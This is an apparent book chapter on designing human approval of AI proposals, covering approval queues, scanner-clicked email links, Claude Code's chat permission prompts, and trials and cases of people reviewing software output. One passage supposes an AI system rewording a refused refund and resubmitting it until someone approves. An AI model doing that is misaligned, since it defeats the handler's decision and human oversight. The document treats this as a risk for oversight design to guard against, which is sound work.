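Some sign-in systems also ask the recipient to repeat part of a message. In simpler systems, a user types her password, the service sends a notification to her phone, and she taps "approve". CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains how attackers exploit these simpler systems. Someone who has stolen a password can trigger hundreds of notifications in a short time. The victim may tap "approve" by accident, to stop the notifications, or because she assumes one of them is for her own sign-in.

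All three mistakes are possible because the same tap works wherever the user is and whatever she thinks she is approving. With number matching, the sign-in screen displays a number that the user has to type into her phone. Only the attacker's screen shows the number for his sign-in, so the victim can't approve it, even to stop the notifications. Each attempt produces a new number, so sending more notifications doesn't help him.

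CISA recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the advice, number matching resists the flood of notifications but remains vulnerable to phishing. An attacker who lures the victim to a fake sign-in page can show her the number from the real one. CISA gives no figures for how many mistaken approvals number matching prevents, and argues only from how the method works. That argument is convincing for accidental taps, because a stray tap can't enter the right number.

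An approval queue could borrow the idea by showing a short code only on the page with the evidence, and requiring that code with every approval. The handler would then have to open the page, but she could copy the code without reading a word of the policy. It would prevent approvals from a locked phone in a coat pocket and do very little about rubber-stamping. (An office that puts its only "approve" button on the evidence page gets the same protection with less typing.)

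CISA also recommends investigating notifications that users refuse, because the service sends one only after somebody enters the correct password. Refusals are useful information in an approval queue too. If a handler refuses a refund and the AI system proposes it again in different words, the software should show her the earlier refusal or send both versions to a supervisor. Otherwise the AI system can resubmit the request until somebody approves it, even without an attacker.

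### One refund sent over several channels

The procedure below is engineering advice, not the result of a trial. It builds on the pattern AWS documents for pausing a workflow and adds rules the Houston study and the sign-in attacks suggest. Suppose a claims handler called Maria must approve the $240 refund, and the office wants to reach her by email, chat and phone notification.

1. The software stores the exact proposal, including the amount, the bank account and the text of the email, together with the policy clause and the cancellation notice. It gives this version a number.
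2. The workflow pauses and issues a reply token. In AWS Step Functions, Amazon's service for running processes with several steps, this is a string of characters that identifies one paused step. The workflow goes no further until a program returns the token with a result.
3. The approval application, which is the program Maria uses to answer, receives the token and keeps it. The application also holds the credentials for returning it, so nothing in Maria's inbox or chat can restart the workflow.
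4. The application makes Maria the owner of the request and sends her one line and a link by each channel. All the copies carry the same request number.
5. Maria opens whichever copy she sees first and signs in. The page shows the proposal and the evidence. Opening it decides nothing.
6. She clicks "approve". The application checks that she is the current owner, that the request is still open, and that the proposal still matches the version on her screen.
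7. In a single database operation, the application changes the request from "open" to "approved" and records her name, the time and the version. If an answer has already arrived from another device, this change fails, and the page shows the existing answer instead.
8. The application returns the token, and the workflow makes the payment. The chat message and the notification change to "approved by Maria, 10:42". The application can't alter an email after delivery, so the link in the email now leads to a page with the same words.

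The seventh step prevents contradictory answers. Without it, Maria could approve on her laptop while her earlier "no" was still on its way from her phone, and the result would depend on which answer each part of the system read first.

If the proposal changes before Maria answers, the application cancels the request and issues a new one. The customer might send a different account number, or a late document might lead the AI system to lower the amount to $210. Her approval of the first version must not release the second, or the payment could go to an account she never saw. If she changes the amount herself, the application can treat her edit and approval as one step, provided the record shows the amount she approved.

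Sending Maria three messages gives her several chances to notice the request, while sending one message each to Maria and two coworkers risks the confusion over responsibility that Singh and colleagues described. If the office wants any of the three to be able to handle the refund, it can post the request in a shared chat with a button marked "take this one". Whoever presses it becomes responsible for the request, and the button disappears for the others.

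### Handing over and timing out

If each request has only one owner, the queue stops when that person is ill, so it needs a rule for handing requests to someone else. The Houston hospital let doctors name a stand-in to receive their alerts while they were away. In the AWS pattern, a timeout sends the paused workflow down a separate branch, which hands over the request or applies the safe default.

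The details of that branch matter more than its existence. Four rules follow from the cases so far:

- A reminder repeats the original request, with the same number. If each reminder created a new request, Maria could approve the refund twice.
- A hand-over replaces the owner. When the refund passes to Maria's colleague Tom, the application tells both of them, and Maria's links now show that Tom has it. If both remained responsible, the office would have rebuilt the Houston double alert.
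- An expired request counts as undecided. The payment stays blocked, but the software doesn't send the customer a refusal, and a supervisor sees the claim on a list of requests that nobody answered.
- An answer that arrives after expiry has no effect, and the page tells the handler so. Otherwise she would reasonably believe that she had dealt with it.

Sample programs tend to omit the third rule. Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* rejects a request if no decision arrives within 24 hours. That is a good way to stop a payment, but an insurer that automatically sent rejection letters on this basis would deny valid claims because reviewers were away. How long each stage should last depends on the volume of requests and the number of staff.

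An approval link need not expire at the same time as the request. Kehoe argues in *Using callback URLs for approval emails with AWS Step Functions* that approval links should stay valid for a long time, because the approver may be away for a week. AWS recommends short expiry times for links that open the evidence without a sign-in. Both recommendations are sensible, but they conflict because the links themselves give access or carry a decision. A link that leads only to a sign-in page does neither, so it can last as long as the request.

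### Why opening a link must not approve anything

AWS's tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* describes a sample program that would need changes before real use. The program sends an email with the name of the workflow run and two links, "Approve" and "Reject", but no evidence for the approver to review. Each link includes the reply token and needs no sign-in, and merely opening it completes the step. The program then records the task as approved by the address the developer entered during set-up, even if the email was forwarded and someone else opened the link. The run times out after an hour without the request going to a second person.

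Mail security systems are a bigger problem than forwarding because they may open the link first, to check whether it leads somewhere malicious. The University of Oxford's *URLs in email opened in transit* warns staff that the university's system may open links in messages and attachments before the recipient sees them and that this can't be prevented.

Kwitny (2023), in *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*, a post on a Microsoft forum, describes a problem at Kwitny's organisation, which emailed staff links for approving and rejecting requests. One week in July 2023, requests began to be approved the moment the email arrived. "Approve" was the first link in the message, and when Kwitny swapped the two links, the requests were rejected instead. Three days later, Kwitny reported finding from logs of network addresses that Microsoft's Defender software was opening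 the links and submitting the answers. This is one user's account, but the effect of swapping the links is hard to explain by human behaviour.

Email security scanners also approved and declined requests in Atlassian's service-desk product when the customer had chosen a setting that let approvers answer without signing in. Atlassian describes the fault in its list of known issues, under *Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks*.

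One-time links make this worse. The links Kehoe describes work only once, and any visit completes the step, so if a scanner opens one first, Maria finds the decision already made. The sample emails from Kehoe and AWS also list "Approve" first, as the emails in Kwitny's organisation did.

Mailing-list senders had the same problem with "unsubscribe" links, and the internet's standards body published a remedy in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017). Anti-spam software often fetches the links in an email's header, and the sender has no mechanical way to tell these visits from a person's. Many senders therefore show a page with a confirmation button, which a person presses and a scanner normally doesn't. To unsubscribe someone without that page, the standard uses a POST request, which browsers can use to submit a form, rather than the GET request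 they use to fetch a page. Mail software may send the POST only with the user's consent.

An approval page can follow the same division, so that a GET request displays the refund and only a POST request from the button records a decision. However, Suped's *Why are email security filters auto clicking links in opt in emails*, a company blog, points out that some scanners load the whole page and run its scripts. If a script submits the form automatically, the scanner will confirm the request without pressing the button. The blog suggests that high-risk forms ask for a short code from the email, which a scanner wouldn't normally copy across.

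Requiring a sign-in is the more reliable fix, because a scanner has no account to sign in with. AWS's *How do I keep mailing list recipients from unsubscribing everyone* gives the same fix for spam filters that trigger unsubscribe links in its notification emails. Atlassian's *Approve and Decline buttons missing from Jira Service Management approvals notification* describes three options customers can choose from, which are buttons that need a sign-in, buttons that don't, and an email with no buttons that sends the approver to the full request. The last option takes the approver a few seconds longer but puts the decision beside the evidence, so it is probably the best default for payments.

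Kwitny instead stopped the false approvals by exempting all mail from the approval system's address from anti-phishing checks. This weakened the organisation's defence against fraudulent email, because, as Kwitny conceded, an outsider could forge that address. ExMSW4319, another forum member, had also objected that if a scanner could trigger an approval, so could anyone who guessed a link, because the process had no authorisation step. Kwitny replied that the links contained long random codes that nobody could guess. Such codes protect against guessing, but they don't stop someone from using a link that has been forwarded to them.

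### Claude Code's prompts in a chat app

Anthropic lets developers answer Claude Code's permission prompts from a chat app, so that the agent doesn't sit idle while they are away from the terminal. The feature is in research preview, with ready-made connections for Telegram, Discord and iMessage. Anthropic's *Channels reference* sets out how it works:

1. A prompt opens in the terminal as usual. Claude Code generates an ID of five random letters and passes the request to a small connecting program.
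2. The connecting program posts the request and the ID in the chat app.
3. The developer replies "yes" or "no", followed by the ID.
4. The connecting program checks who sent the reply and passes it on. Claude Code applies it only if the ID matches an open request.

The prompt in the terminal stays open throughout. Claude Code applies whichever answer arrives first and closes the other copy, much as in the refund procedure. A "yes" sent by chat covers only that action, so developers can't use chat to create the broad standing rules that many have set up at their desks.

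Typing Claude Code's ID ties the answer to one request, which prevents a "yes" for one command from approving the next. In number matching, the user enters a number from another screen, which shows that they can see the sign-in. Claude Code's ID arrives in the same message as the request, so typing it doesn't show that the developer has looked at anything else. If an ID repeats within a session, Claude Code ignores chat answers that carry it, and the developer has to answer at the terminal.

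Anthropic says the connecting program must check the sender's identity, not the chat room's. Checking the room instead would let every member of a group chat approve commands on the developer's computer. Because anyone who can reply through the channel can approve, Anthropic advises developers to include only people they trust with that authority on the list of permitted senders.

Older versions of Claude Code cut the command preview in approval messages to 200 characters, which would hide most of a dense one-line script. Current versions send commands of up to 3,500 characters in full. For longer commands, they send the beginning and the end, with a count of the characters left out, so the reader can still see a dangerous ending. They also neutralise invisible characters and characters that reverse text direction, either of which could make a command look like something else. Claude Code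 replaces access keys and tokens it recognises with a marker before sending the text to the chat app, but never masks a command, file path or destination. A secret without a recognisable prefix, such as an ordinary password, reaches the chat app unmasked.

All of this helps only if the connecting program displays the command. The sample code in an earlier copy of Anthropic's reference shows the tool's name and a description but leaves out the preview, which takes one more line of code to add. For shell commands, the description is normally Claude's own account of what the command does, so a developer who copied that sample would be approving the agent's summary of its action. The second principle of the consent ledger addresses this weakness.

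Claude Code asks whether to trust a project or connect to a new server only in the terminal. These decisions have wider effects than approving one command. The reference is a technical specification and gives no data on how carefully people answer from their phones. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command while using a full screen, and there is little reason to expect more care from people answering on their phones while out.

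### What a button, a reply and a spoken yes can decide

The entries in this table are engineering judgements based on what each answer establishes. None of them comes from an experiment.

| Answer | What it establishes | What it can reasonably decide |
|---|---|---|
| Opened email link | Somebody, or some software, fetched the page | Nothing |
| Email reply | A message came from an address that looks like the handler's | A question, or a request to hold the action |
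| Tap on a phone notification | Somebody had the handler's phone | Taking ownership, or holding the action |
| Chat button, or typed reply with an ID | The handler's chat account answered this particular request | A small, reversible action that the message shows in full |
| Spoken yes | Somebody who answered the handler's number agreed to what they thought they heard | Confirming receipt, or holding the action |
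| Button on a signed-in page | The handler's account approved this version, with the evidence available | Any decision that the office lets one person make |

The weaker answers can stop an action but not start one. If an outsider forges an email that puts the refund on hold, the customer waits a little longer and Maria finds out when she next signs in, but if the email could approve the refund, the money might be gone. A hold is also safer than a refusal, because refusing a valid claim does real harm. The hold has to appear on the owner's list and needs its own time limit, or the request can get lost.

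Approvers may also qualify their answers when they reply by email. Maria might write "Yes, but only the $210" or "fine if the airline hasn't paid already". A program that looks for words like "yes" or "fine" would approve the full $240 in the first case and ignore her condition in the second. The office could use a language model to interpret the replies, but then a second AI system would be deciding what Maria meant. Sending her a link to the request, with her comment already filled in, would be much simpler.

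A chat button avoids the ambiguity because it has a fixed meaning and belongs to one request, but a chat message has little room for details. Maria can judge a request to move a meeting with a colleague in chat, since everything she needs fits in the message. The important facts about the refund are in the policy and the airline's records, which don't fit, so that message should offer only a link and a "hold" button.

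A spoken yes over the phone is the weakest form of human approval. It doesn't show what the speaker agreed to, and the phone number is poor proof of who is speaking. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* treats sign-in codes sent by text or voice call as a last resort, partly because criminals can have a victim's number transferred to their own phone. A criminal who took over an approver's number this way would also receive the approval calls.

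Read-back can fix the first weakness. The caller asks Maria to state what she is approving, rather than asking "do you approve the refund?", and she answers "$240, to the account ending 4417, for the cancelled flight". Her answer may reveal a wrong amount or account, which a bare "yes" would not. The second weakness remains, so Maria should still confirm the payment on the signed-in page. The call is useful for getting her to that page, as the researchers' calls in Houston apparently got half of the clinicians to act. It is less suited to making the decision itself, particularly when a customer is waiting on another line.

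## Reviewing AI during and after a phone call

A handler reviewing an emailed draft can reread it, look up the policy and finish later. On the phone, she is already listening and speaking, and the caller notices pauses. If she spends 25 seconds reading the elbow draft, she either leaves the caller in silence or takes in only part of what the caller says. An organisation can ask for her decision while the caller is talking, while the caller is on hold, or after the call.

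### During the call: cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers have to decide while the caller is talking. If a patient's heart has stopped, the dispatcher has to recognise this from a bystander's description, send the right vehicles and talk the caller through CPR. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of AI support for recognising cardiac arrest, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019.

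The software analyzed calls as they happened and, every second, estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the estimate passed a set threshold, the software randomly either showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or logged the alert without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert or accept it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. Each alert was therefore much like a request in an approval queue that the dispatcher had only seconds to answer.

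The researchers randomized 5,242 calls, then removed the false alarms and some others, such as repeat calls about the same incident. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
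| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The alerts made little or no difference. Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with them, with a simple 95% interval from 1.6 points lower to 6.8 points higher.

The software alone detected 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests among all the calls it processed, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. In the group with alerts, dispatchers still missed 22 arrests that the software had flagged on their screens.

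Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also want a model that raises fewer false alarms, since 82% of the alerts dispatchers saw were false. Only about five alerts a day appeared across the whole centre, so dispatchers seem more likely to have reasonably doubted them than to have grown used to ignoring them.

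According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software gave no reasons for its predictions. This probably mattered too, because a dispatcher who doubts an alert can then check it only by asking the caller more questions, such as whether the patient is breathing normally, and she would have asked those anyway. This would explain why recognition came only slightly sooner after a visible alert (20 seconds) than after a hidden one (22 seconds).

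The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. It covered only cardiac arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so the alerts could add at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without one.

The researchers calculate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That 2.7% increase in ambulances may well be worth it. An emergency service could send an ambulance automatically after each alert and let the dispatcher cancel it, because calling an ambulance back is easier than making up for a delay. The trial didn't test this, and an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable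 to other patients.

Later research has added little about how dispatchers respond to alerts. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomized trials, and one of those was the Copenhagen trial. In the other, by Spangler and colleagues, software helped rank low-priority patients when ambulances were scarce, and the share of correct rankings rose from 62.5% to 68.3%. AI support may suit ranking better than live calls, because the dispatcher is comparing patients rather than following a conversation. But the confidence interval for the improvement starts at no effect, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

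They also describe a retrospective study by Byrsell and colleagues, in which software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. This confirms that the software is fast, but speed was not the problem in Copenhagen. Lee and colleagues think AI is far from routine use in emergency dispatch.

### Mid-call: a refund that needs approval

Suppose the customer with the cancelled flight phones the insurer and an AI voice agent answers. It takes her details, checks the policy and proposes the $240 refund, which needs Maria's approval.

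Maria can read an email draft before it reaches the customer, but on the phone the customer hears each sentence as soon as the AI system produces it. She can still approve or refuse the payment, but if the voice agent has already said "you're covered", refusing would break a promise. The office should therefore restrict the agent throughout the call to statements such as "I have what we need, and a colleague will decide".

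The office can then put the customer on hold, transfer the call or phone the customer back. The comparison is based on engineering reasoning and some timings borrowed from other settings, not on a trial with voice agents.

Holding the line keeps the customer available for questions. The review itself needn't take long, since volunteers using the consent ledger took a median of 33 seconds per decision. Finding a free handler may take much longer. For a single handler, the simplest textbook model of a queue gives:

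average wait before the review starts = average review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

If each review takes one minute and reviews take up half of Maria's time (a busy share of 50%), a customer waits one minute on average. The average wait rises to four minutes at 80% and nine minutes at 90%. Holding calls therefore works only if somebody has time to spare. The office could arrange this by letting held calls interrupt Maria's work on written requests. Twelve held calls an hour would take up 20% of her time, and the average wait would be about 15 seconds. However, the written reviews would suffer from the interruptions, and knowing that a customer is on hold gives Maria a reason to approve quickly.

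Transferring the call with a summary lets Maria hear the customer herself, but like the dispatcher, she has to read one thing while listening to another. A handover can be short. In Copenhagen, the conference call in which police pass an emergency to the medical dispatcher took about 15 seconds on average. A disputed refund would probably take longer, since those calls were between people trained to pass on emergencies.

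The summary should give the amount, the account, the facts still in doubt and anything the voice agent has already told the customer. Leaving the AI system's recommendation off the first screen would be better, because Maria could then ask what happened and form a view before she sees it. Having to repeat the story may irritate a customer who has just told it to a machine. This option also takes more of Maria's time than the other two, because she has to finish the call.

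Phoning the customer back removes the time pressure. The voice agent gives her a request number and a time by which she will have an answer, and the request goes into the ordinary queue with the recording, the policy and the cancellation notice attached. But she may miss the call. She may also reasonably suspect fraud, so whoever phones shouldn't ask for bank details. Sending the answer in writing avoids both problems, but if the voice agent didn't ask a necessary question, somebody still has to contact her again.

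For the $240 refund, a later answer is probably best. The insurer's email allowed five days for the money to arrive, so two more hours hardly matter. If a customer is stranded at an airport and needs a hotel room tonight, the voice agent should transfer the call. Keeping the customer on hold works for small payments when the evidence fits on one screen and a handler is free. If the hold lasts longer than, say, two minutes, the voice agent should offer a callback and leave the request undecided.

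### After the call: job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a recruitment company that makes every hiring decision after the interview. The company recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The 67,056 eligible ones were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter (13,557), an AI voice agent (40,103) or the applicant's choice of the two (13,396).

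The voice agent followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics and room for follow-up questions. It began by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. Afterwards a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, rated the interview from 1 to 3 with a short written reason, and decided whether to make an offer. For human-led interviews, this was the recruiter who had conducted the interview, while for AI-led interviews a scheduling program assigned a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant.

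Most recruiters (61%) expected the AI-led interviews to be of lower quality, and 48% expected fewer of the people hired through them to stay. Both groups were wrong about the results:

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The later outcomes make it unlikely that the offer rate rose simply because recruiters had become careless with interviews they hadn't conducted. For every 10,000 applicants, AI-led interviews led to about 103 more offers and 80 more people still in the job after a month. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* also reports that the people hired were no less productive.

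The most likely reason is that recruiters had better evidence. AI-led interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human-led ones. Some AI-led interviews also failed in ways that human-led ones did not. About 5% ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and technical faults disrupted 7%.

Recruiters gave AI-led interviews slightly higher ratings but relied less on those ratings when deciding on offers. Among applicants who came in person, a rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points if the recruiter had conducted the interview and by 7.1 points if the AI had. After AI-led interviews, recruiters gave somewhat more weight to the language test instead. Perhaps recruiters trust a conversation less when they weren't part of it. The ratings may also have been less informative, because more of the AI-led interviews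 received the middle score.

The recruiters made the decision themselves instead of approving one made by an AI. They received evidence the AI had collected, without a recommendation to accept or reject, so they had no AI verdict to defer to. An insurer could do the same by having its voice agent gather the facts of a claim without proposing an amount.

Reviewing someone else's conversation takes effort. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews, but doesn't make clear whether this is working time or time until the decision. Recruiters have already heard the interviews they conduct themselves. The study may be biased because Jabarian, one of the researchers, became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company afterwards. However, the researchers had registered the study in advance, and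 the company had no part in the analysis.

### The next morning: reports to a child-protection hotline

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which the decision came even later. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county. The county's hotline receives reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, mostly from people such as teachers, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. Most reports then go to a team of about five social workers, who meet the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator.

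A team member first read the full account of the call aloud. For families randomly assigned to the intervention group, someone, usually the supervisor, could then open a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The team kept talking until everyone agreed. For the other families, the screen showed no score and the meeting continued as usual.

The score came from a fairly simple statistical model, which used past records to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model didn't use the new allegation, so a child with no history could have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. The social workers practised on examples like this before the trial so that they wouldn't decide by the score alone.

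Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Teams investigated about the same share of reports as before but chose different families, and they did not simply pick the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that seeing the score led them to focus more on changes in the family's circumstances.

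These results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers specified the separate hospital outcomes in advance but not how to combine them into an index.

The score summarized years of records that a social worker would otherwise have had to look up, and the team saw it after hearing the allegation. The Copenhagen alert, by contrast, gave the dispatcher a second opinion on a conversation she was already hearing, and she had no way to examine that opinion. Grimon and Mills also think that deciding as a group may have helped the team.

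### Whether a later decision is a better one

None of these three trials tested whether people review AI output better after a call than during it. They randomized whether a dispatcher saw an alert, who interviewed an applicant and whether a team saw a score, but not when anyone made a decision. In Colorado, for example, teams with and without the score both met the next morning.

In the recruitment experiment, some decisions came during the interview itself. Going by the transcripts, human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet some requirement, compared with about 7% of AI-led interviews. More applicants in the AI group therefore finished the interview and had a chance of a considered decision. This may explain part of the rise in offers, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of better questions.

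An insurer could fairly easily run a direct test of whether a live caller makes review worse. It could randomly assign refund requests from calls to be decided either during a hold or within two hours, show handlers the same evidence in both cases, add a few planted tests, and compare the rates of unsafe approvals. It would also need to count how many customers hang up or phone again.

Until somebody does this, the best case for deciding later is practical. The evidence needed for a good decision is often in records that the handler can't read while talking. Deciding later gives her time to read them and to ask a colleague.

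After the call, Maria can no longer ask the caller anything, so the voice agent has to ask the important questions before it hangs up. For the refund, it should ask whether the airline has already paid and read back the account number. Maria should have the recording as well as the transcript. Lee and colleagues summarise two studies of emergency calls, one using simulated calls, in which the best speech-recognition models had word error rates of 16% and 42%. Newer software is probably better, but a transcript that turns "fifteen" into "fifty" still looks normal. Deferred decisions can also pile up until somebody approves them in bulk.

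Delay does far more harm on some calls than on others. Nobody can postpone a decision about a cardiac arrest. Grimon and Mills say that most reports in Colorado go to the morning meeting, so one that arrives on Friday evening would ordinarily wait until Monday, and a child may spend the weekend in danger. Presumably the most urgent reports don't wait for the meeting. Job applicants often apply to several recruiters at once, so a recruiter who decides slowly can lose a good applicant to a competitor.

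Waiting two hours for the $240 does the customer little harm, but waiting two weeks may do a good deal if she needs the money for another flight. The voice agent could ask "do you need an answer today?" and move her request up the queue if she says yes. Some customers will say yes even when their request isn't urgent, so the office would have to check whether the answers still identify urgent requests.

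## Bulk approval of case files in insurance, immigration and the courts

Decisions that can wait tend to pile up, and an office with thousands of files will look for a quick way to clear them. An American health insurer, the UK's immigration ministry and a court in Los Angeles all have queues like this. The person each file is about isn't on the phone or in the room, so nobody objects when a handler approves a bad request.

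Approving a case here means accepting the software's proposal, which may be to refuse to pay a patient's bill or to take a step towards deporting someone. In such cases, an unsafe approval allows a denial or enforcement action that should not have gone ahead.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In autumn 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed a letter calling the test not medically necessary. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, reported his case in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former staff, several of them anonymous.

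Cigna calls the system behind the letter PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". By ProPublica's account, it works like this:

1. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each test or treatment.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
3. Software compares the two codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays and no person looks at the claim.
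4. If they don't match, the software sends a proposed denial to a medical director.
5. The director signs the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It is much simpler than a language model, but the approval step is the same as in the other queues, since software proposes a decision and a person signs it. A more capable system would not have given the directors more time to review each case.

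According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 of them.

Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the volume is enough to show that nobody could have read much. A full-time employee works roughly 330 hours in two months. If the director with 121,000 denials had done nothing else, she would have had about 10 seconds for each, less than the 16 seconds that volunteers in the consent-ledger experiment took over a one-line prompt. (This assumes that the internal spreadsheet counts denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.)

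Van Terheyden might still have been denied if the director had read more slowly. If she saw only a procedure code and a diagnosis code that didn't match, she could not have known that his symptoms justified the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the blood test.

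### Why fast approval was the point

Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims without reviewing them. Former executives told ProPublica that it could cost a few hundred dollars to process an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it. Many of the claims were worth less than that.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and it went on to do so. It had estimated that the change would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna would have saved by denying them. The change would save money only if the doctors did not do an ordinary review.

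This is a different problem from habituation. If tired handlers have stopped reading, a manager can give them fewer requests or better evidence, but here careful reading would have removed the financial reason for having the queue. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so their employer could see how fast they worked. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that Cigna measured accuracy the same way.

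### Cigna's reply

Cigna says PxDx exists to pay doctors faster and covers only about 50 low-cost procedures. The company says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. The process begins after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. The treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code or appeal, and a provider in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for the unpaid amount. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and that its directors have no incentive to deny claims.

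Much of this may be true and still not answer the complaint. A fraction of 1% of a large insurer's claims can be 300,000 claims. The 94% figure covers claims that the software accepted, which never reach a medical director, so it doesn't measure how directors treat the rest. Neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's report gives the useful number, which is how often a director looked at a proposed denial and refused to sign it.

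Cigna has described the review more specifically in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, Cigna claims that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate without giving another. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

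He also argued that the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and he could be right about most of them. If the list is good, a mismatch usually means the plan doesn't cover the test. A director who signs 50 denials in ten seconds is rubber-stamping them even if they are all correct, but this only causes harm when the list is wrong or somebody has typed the wrong code.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

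Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed some of them to argue that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and broke California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News reported that he thought letting software decide so long as "a medical director pushes the button" would conflict with the plan's plain wording. He was ruling on the patients' allegations, before either side had proved anything.

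Three of the six patients left the case at that stage because the judge accepted Cigna's argument that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna made a similar point about a suit in Connecticut, telling Healthcare Dive that the disputed claim had never gone through PxDx. Patients evidently struggle to tell which process produced their denial, which makes batch approvals in particular harder for them to challenge.

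A fourth patient left the California case on August 12, 2026, under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Two patients remain, and only one still has a claim under California law. On August 24, the parties asked in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to postpone several dates so that Cigna's last corporate witness could testify in mid-October. On that schedule, the patients would ask the court by October 29 to let them represent everyone in the same position, and written arguments on that request would run until March 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, but more than three years after ProPublica's report, no court has decided how much Cigna's doctors reviewed.

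### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies business rules to the ministry's records and recommends a next action for each person who matches. Managers can narrow the results, which are sorted by priority. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

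Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes what the campaign group learned about IPIC after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Home Office training materials mention recommendations about deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

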